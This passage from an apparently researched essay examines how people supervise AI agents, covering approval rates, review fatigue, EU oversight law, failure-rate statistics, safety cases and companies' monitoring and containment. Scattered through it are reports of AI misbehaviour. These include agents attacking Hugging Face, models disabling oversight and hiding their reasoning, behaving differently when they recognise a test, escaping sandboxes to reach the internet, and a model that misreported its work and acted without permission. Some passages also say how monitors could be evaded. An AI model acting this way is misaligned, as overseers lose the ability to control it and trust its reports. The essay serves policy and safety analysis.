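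This is plausible, but The Decoder emphasised how little the interruptions had increased. If experienced users' turns contain more actions, the number of interruptions per action may not have risen. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so many had nothing to do with catching dangerous mistakes. In a broader sample of agents, Anthropic estimated that people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

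People who approve requests do worse in more recent figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are presumably safe. To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

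Suppose testers like these reviewed the actions in the earlier example, where the unsupervised value was 4. Catching 13.6% of the bad actions would add 0.68, out of a possible gain of 5. If they also blocked 3% of the good actions, the share of all requests that real users refuse, they would lose 0.27. After 50 requests, they would catch only 5% of the bad actions and add 0.25, slightly less than they would lose by blocking good ones. The off-switch game's model of human error also overestimates such reviewers, because it assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake.

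An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If both the tester and the check had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, six more than the check did alone. Anthropic, which benefits if customers leave agents running for longer, published this comparison to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers may have cared less than an ordinary user would, because they weren't working on their own projects and none of the commands could do damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and a dangerous command unrelated to the work in progress should be fairly easy to notice.

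Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users had chosen how to supervise, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In a larger study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is ample time to form a habit of clicking "yes".

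### What long tasks add

An agent on a long task can easily take more actions than anyone could review, as in the Bun port. If it takes 2,000 in a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. The problem is worse when actions take effect immediately, because by the time a supervisor understands one, they can only clean up after it.

Reviewers of long tasks also lose track of the context. An agent might ask to delete a folder on the third day, and whether this is safe may depend on what it put there on the first day. The reviewer could spend an hour finding out, or just approve the request. Steps that look harmless separately can do harm together. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a test folder on Monday, then publish the folder on Wednesday so that a contractor can see the test results. A reviewer who sees only the second step might not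 realize that it exposes the records.

Some work is too difficult for the reviewer to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with a person who lacks some of the robot's information. In the worst case, the reviewer in the earlier example knows that 90% of the actions are good but can't tell which ones. Even a perfectly rational reviewer should then approve every action, since approving them is worth 4 on average and blocking them is worth 0. Some rubber-stamping therefore comes from missing information rather than laziness, and telling the reviewer to concentrate won't help.

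Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run and test it before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Supervisors may also lose that expertise after a few years of watching an agent do the work, as Bainbridge warned.

### Asking people less often

People might supervise better if they had fewer and more important decisions to make. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, and describes a setting in which Claude presents its whole plan for approval before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions, so they evidently read the plans. Some rejections may just mean that they wanted something different. A plan approved at the start also can't cover everything the agent will run into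 days later.

Another approach is to require approval only before steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of agents' actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would need 16 approvals, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would finish in under three hours. But the estimate came from Claude, which saw only the context around each action. Some actions also become irreversible because nobody notices them in time. For example, a company can restore a wrongly edited database only until it overwrites the backup.

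In review by exception, a person sees only the actions flagged as suspicious. Suppose two of the 2,000 daily actions are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The person then has about 22 actions to review each day, and roughly one in 12 is harmful, instead of one in 1,000. They can take their time, and they have a reason to stay alert. However, the filter misses about one harmful action every five days, and nobody reviews it. If the filter flags too much, people will also start to ignore it.

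An agent can also ask for help, which is the closest thing in practice to waiting in the off-switch game. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. About a third of all its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic admits that Claude may not be asking at the right moments. The most dangerous misunderstandings may be those an agent doesn't notice and so doesn't ask about.

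Summaries can restore some of the context a supervisor has lost. But an agent's summary of its own work will leave out mistakes the agent didn't notice, so the supervisor also needs records the agent can't edit. Other AI systems can do part of the monitoring, since they don't get bored, but they may miss the same things as the agent they monitor.

### Meaningful human control

A person may approve every action and still have no real influence, so having a person present is a poor test of human control. In the debate on autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners instead call for "meaningful human control", but they have often disagreed about what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drew on philosophical work about free will and responsibility to try to define it, and proposed two conditions that any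 autonomous system must meet.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that what the system does always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

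Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs. A driverless car could satisfy both if it reliably put pedestrians' safety ahead of speed and someone at the company properly understood it and was accountable for it. An agent whose operator approves 300 commands a day without reading them satisfies neither, because it would do the same things whatever the operator's values were, and the operator doesn't understand what they are approving.

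The attack on Hugging Face failed the tracking condition, because the people running the test had good reasons not to want it and the agents went ahead anyway. It is less clear whether the attack met the tracing condition. People at OpenAI chose the test and switched off the filters, but probably none of them understood what the agents might do.

This account is more useful for explaining why control has failed than for helping an engineer judge whether there is enough of it. A system can respond to people's reasons to varying degrees, and those people may disagree. In the care-home example, the purchasing manager wanted lower costs, while the nurses would have wanted the generator repaired quickly. Both reasons are relevant, and the tracking condition doesn't specify which should have prevailed.

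### What European law expects of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act specifies what people supervising "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but normally not an agent that only writes code. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, whoever supplies a high-risk system must enable its human overseers to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for faults, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop the system.

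Companies don't have to comply yet. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

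Being aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address system design or the conditions of use, both of which can cause the bias. It also points out that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A court can check whether a manual contained a warning, but it would struggle to establish whether an overseer still had that warning in mind while working.

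Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and argued that they assume abilities people mostly don't have. Evidence suggests that people can't reliably judge an algorithm's advice or correct its mistakes. He thinks requiring oversight makes things worse, because it gives governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms, and the overseer can end up taking the blame while being the operator in name only. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, also quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases and little time.

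Green wants institutions to take over much of this responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would be slow, and Green designed it for public bodies, not for a software company that changes its agents every few weeks. But the demand for evidence is reasonable for any organisation, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that some can be collected. A company might comply with Article 14 by training its overseers and giving them a stop button, yet they might still catch only one dangerous action in seven. Green's rule would require the company to find this out before relying on them.

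## What evidence would justify leaving an agent unsupervised

An organisation that wants to run an agent without an operator could face a demand like Green's, except that it would have to show that the agent does well enough alone. Some researchers think no evidence should be enough to justify this.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which of the developers' functions to run, when and how. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run new code beyond the limits its developers set, and argues that the risk to people rises as they give up control. Up to the fourth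 level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block some breaches in advance, but an agent that writes its own code can cause breaches nobody foresaw.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines "fully autonomous" differently. It uses a scale from 1990 in which a level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. A fully autonomous system is a level 3 system with no responsible human oversight.

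Neither definition separates agents that have an operator from agents that don't. The Bun agents wrote and ran code for 11 days, so they are arguably fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, even though Sumner was watching them. They are not fully autonomous under Adewumi and colleagues' definition, because Sumner set their objective. An agent that keeps a website running for six months with nobody watching doesn't meet that definition either, as long as it sticks to the goal someone gave it.

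The best example in favour of human control is from 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the alarm was false only by comparing one warning system with another, as Mitchell and colleagues recount. This is an excellent reason not to let a computer launch missiles, but those people had a second source of information and time to consult it, whereas someone approving an agent's two-hundredth command of the day often has neither.

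Giving up human control doesn't always raise the risk. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous ones than people did. A company that moved approval from those people to the check would have become safer.

Adewumi and colleagues offer 12 arguments for human oversight, which vary widely in strength. One is that AI destroys jobs and oversight would preserve some, but that is a reason to employ supervisors even if they catch no errors. Another cites a count of AI incidents that stayed below 100 for seven years and then rose above 600 after early 2023. The count comes from news reports, and both the use of AI and press interest in it grew enormously after ChatGPT launched.

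Adewumi and colleagues' strongest argument is that an AI system may change its goal, evade control and leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. They cite experiments in which models tried to disable oversight when researchers pushed them hard towards a goal. The breaches of 2026 make this argument more convincing than it was in 2025. It also weakens any case for autonomy based on testing, because a system that hides its behaviour can pass the tests. However, it supports only oversight that would detect such behaviour, and Adewumi and colleagues leave developers to decide what responsible oversight involves.

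They also answer six objections. One is that safety methods are improving. They reply that these methods don't guarantee safety, even though Anthropic reported that one of them reduced harmful outputs by 95%. But human oversight doesn't guarantee safety either. They refuse to put a time limit on their position because some of their arguments will always apply. However, their argument from how models behave could stop applying if models stopped behaving that way and people could tell.

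### Autonomy that grows with the record

The main alternative is to let an agent do more alone as its record improves. Feng and colleagues, who devised the five user roles, also proposed certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI applies a similar idea to its models in three stages. A model first works in sealed research environments, then does practical jobs for employees, and finally goes to customers. It must pass a safety review before each move.

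Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, propose something comparable for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. These limits would apply to what a system can do, not to how closely people watch it. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-intentioned system could escape human control if people no longer understood what it was doing. Their proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

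Another argument for autonomy is that supervision can do more harm than good. Adewumi and colleagues discuss a version from Johnsen (2025), which holds that people are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up progress. They reply that people who no longer contribute anything lose their sense of worth. This is a good reason to give people worthwhile jobs, but it isn't obvious that watching a machine that rarely fails is a worthwhile job. Adewumi and colleagues also cite Riesen, who defends autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that he doesn't explain how anyone would check that reliability.

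Delay is often the largest cost of requiring human approval. Suppose an agent repairs a shop's website when it goes down at night, each minute offline costs £100, and an operator takes ten minutes to wake up and approve the repair. Approval then costs £1,000 each time. Suppose also that one in 50 of the agent's repairs is harmful, a harmful repair costs £20,000 on average, and the operator would catch half of them. Approval then saves an average of £200 per repair, so the shop would do better to let the agent act without it.

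Companies may remove people without doing this calculation. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi predicts that companies will remove human operators once they contribute nothing, and that competition will push companies to give AI systems more and more authority. He regards this as a danger, and the pressure is harder to resist if nobody has measured what the operators contribute.

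### What a clean record shows

If an agent fails at a rate p and its runs are independent, the chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is about 5%. Anyone who sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper bound after n clean runs is

p < 3/n, approximately,

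because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If each run lasts a week, 3,000 runs take about 58 agent-years, but a company that can afford to run 3,000 copies of the agent at once could finish them in a week.

Any failure lengthens the test. The company then needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim after one failure, and about 6,300 after two. Even an agent that meets the requirement may not pass. One that fails once in 2,000 runs on average, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000 in a reasonable time, a company therefore needs an agent that fails much less often than that.

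Much of the evidence could come from ordinary supervised work, if the company counts each necessary intervention as a failure. At 500 similar tasks a day, it would have 3,000 runs within a week. But a run with no recorded failure counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. If people notice a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs becomes 3/(dn). After 3,000 such runs, the bound is 1 in 500 if supervisors notice half of failures, and 1 in 136 if they notice 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

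### When the bound fails

Repeating the same tasks can provide less evidence than testing new ones. Suppose the 3,000 runs cover 100 tasks, each done 30 times, and the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The company then has only 100 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Copies that can talk to each other aren't independent either, as OpenAI found when hundreds of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

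The tests must also resemble the work the agent will do. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers vouch for a system only under stated conditions, called its operational design domain. They may be able to list those conditions for a factory robot, but an agent that works for a week with a web browser could encounter almost anything. The purchasing agent in the care-home example might have handled 3,000 contracts perfectly before any home admitted a resident who needed electrical equipment to breathe.

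A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated this. If an agent recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those nine, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. The effect can also make a model look worse than it is, since Mythos 5 did some of its damage while writing that it was in a simulation. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

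Finally, the record belongs to one model, and companies replace models quickly. In late September 2026, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

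A customer with 3,000 clean runs of GPT-6 Astra would have learned little about GPT-6.1. Anyone who wants to rely on a long record has to keep the old model in service or repeat the tests for each new one. Misreporting work and exceeding permission are also worse faults in an agent that works alone, because its owner depends on it to avoid both.

### Files, payments and a chemical plant

The failure rate an owner can accept depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose each run lasts a week and the owner will tolerate an average loss of £1 a run. The losses in this table are invented.

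| Agent | Loss from a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts files that have a backup | £20 | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Pays suppliers, up to £500 | £500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| Pays suppliers, up to £50,000 | £50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Runs a chemical plant | £100 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The file sorter needs little testing because someone can use the backup to undo its mistakes. Without it, the same mistake might destroy £5,000 worth of work, and the owner would need 15,000 clean runs instead of 60. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It prioritises AI capabilities that meet several conditions, one of which is that the severe harm they could cause is "instantaneous or irremediable". It listed long-range autonomy only as a research area because that capability didn't yet meet all the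 conditions.

The two payment agents differ only in how much damage they can do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with access to someone's bank account to shop for them could drain the account. The owner can prevent this by giving the agent a separate account with £500 in it. The agent is no more reliable, but the owner needs only a hundredth as much evidence to leave it unsupervised.

The 300 million clean weeks needed for the chemical plant are about 5.8 million agent-years, so no test could justify leaving the plant to an agent on its record alone. A human operator who caught nine dangerous errors in ten would reduce this only to 30 million weeks. A separate automatic shutdown system could reduce it much further. If that system failed to stop only one dangerous error in 10,000, the agent would need a rate of one dangerous error per 10,000 weeks, which 30,000 clean weeks could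 demonstrate. That is still 577 agent-years, though much of the testing could take place in simulation if the simulation is good enough. The plant's owner should probably demand more than this, since nobody can offset a death against an average of £1 a week.

The calculation multiplies two failure rates, so it works only if the failures are independent. If the agent can reprogram the shutdown system, one bad decision could cause both failures. Software containment has this weakness. When OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments, they found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But barriers that contain one model may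 fail against its successor, so developers need to retest containment whenever they retest the agent.

### Safety cases

Test runs alone can't establish very low failure rates, so engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine them with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. One for the smaller payment agent might include the claims that the account never holds more than £500, that the bank won't allow an overdraft, and that the agent can't move money in from elsewhere. A critic could challenge a particular claim, for instance by pointing out that the agent can read the finance director's email and ask the bank to raise the limit.

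*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think an AI system is safe enough. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because the methods used in aviation and nuclear power are hard to match for systems that change so much with each new level of ability.

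Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, several senior managers review the case and each can veto the run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The automatic pause would suit many working agents, because an agent would stop if its operator slept through an alert. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, so they don't address when a customer can leave a finished product unsupervised.

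In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects the decisions to rest on unprincipled judgements made under commercial pressure, so that companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval. This is a serious objection to relying on safety cases for the most capable models, but it is much weaker for the £500 payment agent, whose safety case depends mainly on the bank's limits and hardly at all on the agent's intentions.

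### How OpenAI decided to stop and restart

OpenAI's decisions since the Hugging Face attack have relied on testing, containment and monitoring. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer to gather more evidence from smaller runs, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

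OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Software inspects activity as the model produces each token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. People look only at what the software flags, and the agents may have up to an hour before anyone stops them. Agents as fast as Bun's can do a great deal in that time, so this kind of monitoring is better at shortening incidents than preventing them.

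OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. OpenAI hoped to train its base model further for later versions of GPT-6, and in November it still gave GPT-6.1 as an example of a model it was holding back.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, on stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) adds that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether it was worthwhile for one company acting alone to cut its data centres off from the internet. He thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. Using stored web pages avoids some of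 that disruption, but an agent trained only on copies will still encounter the live internet when customers use it.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this as of October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

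According to InfoCom, Anthropic had also decided by 1 December to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident.

### Inviting outsiders in

Companies have a strong interest in finding their own agents safe, so in September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access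 in AI safety push*, experts still worry that the companies choose their own reviewers.

In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their safeguards and whether anyone could tell. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

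thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined.

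METR's job at OpenAI is the most useful one for judging whether a clean record is accurate. It will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. If outsiders re-examined 3,000 supposedly clean runs of an agent and found nine failures, the best estimate of its failure rate would be at least 3 in 1,000, rather than the rate below 1 in 1,000 that the clean record suggested. A bank or hospital that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the same kind of search of its own records, because METR's search covers how a model behaves in OpenAI's training, not how it behaves in the bank's or hospital's work.
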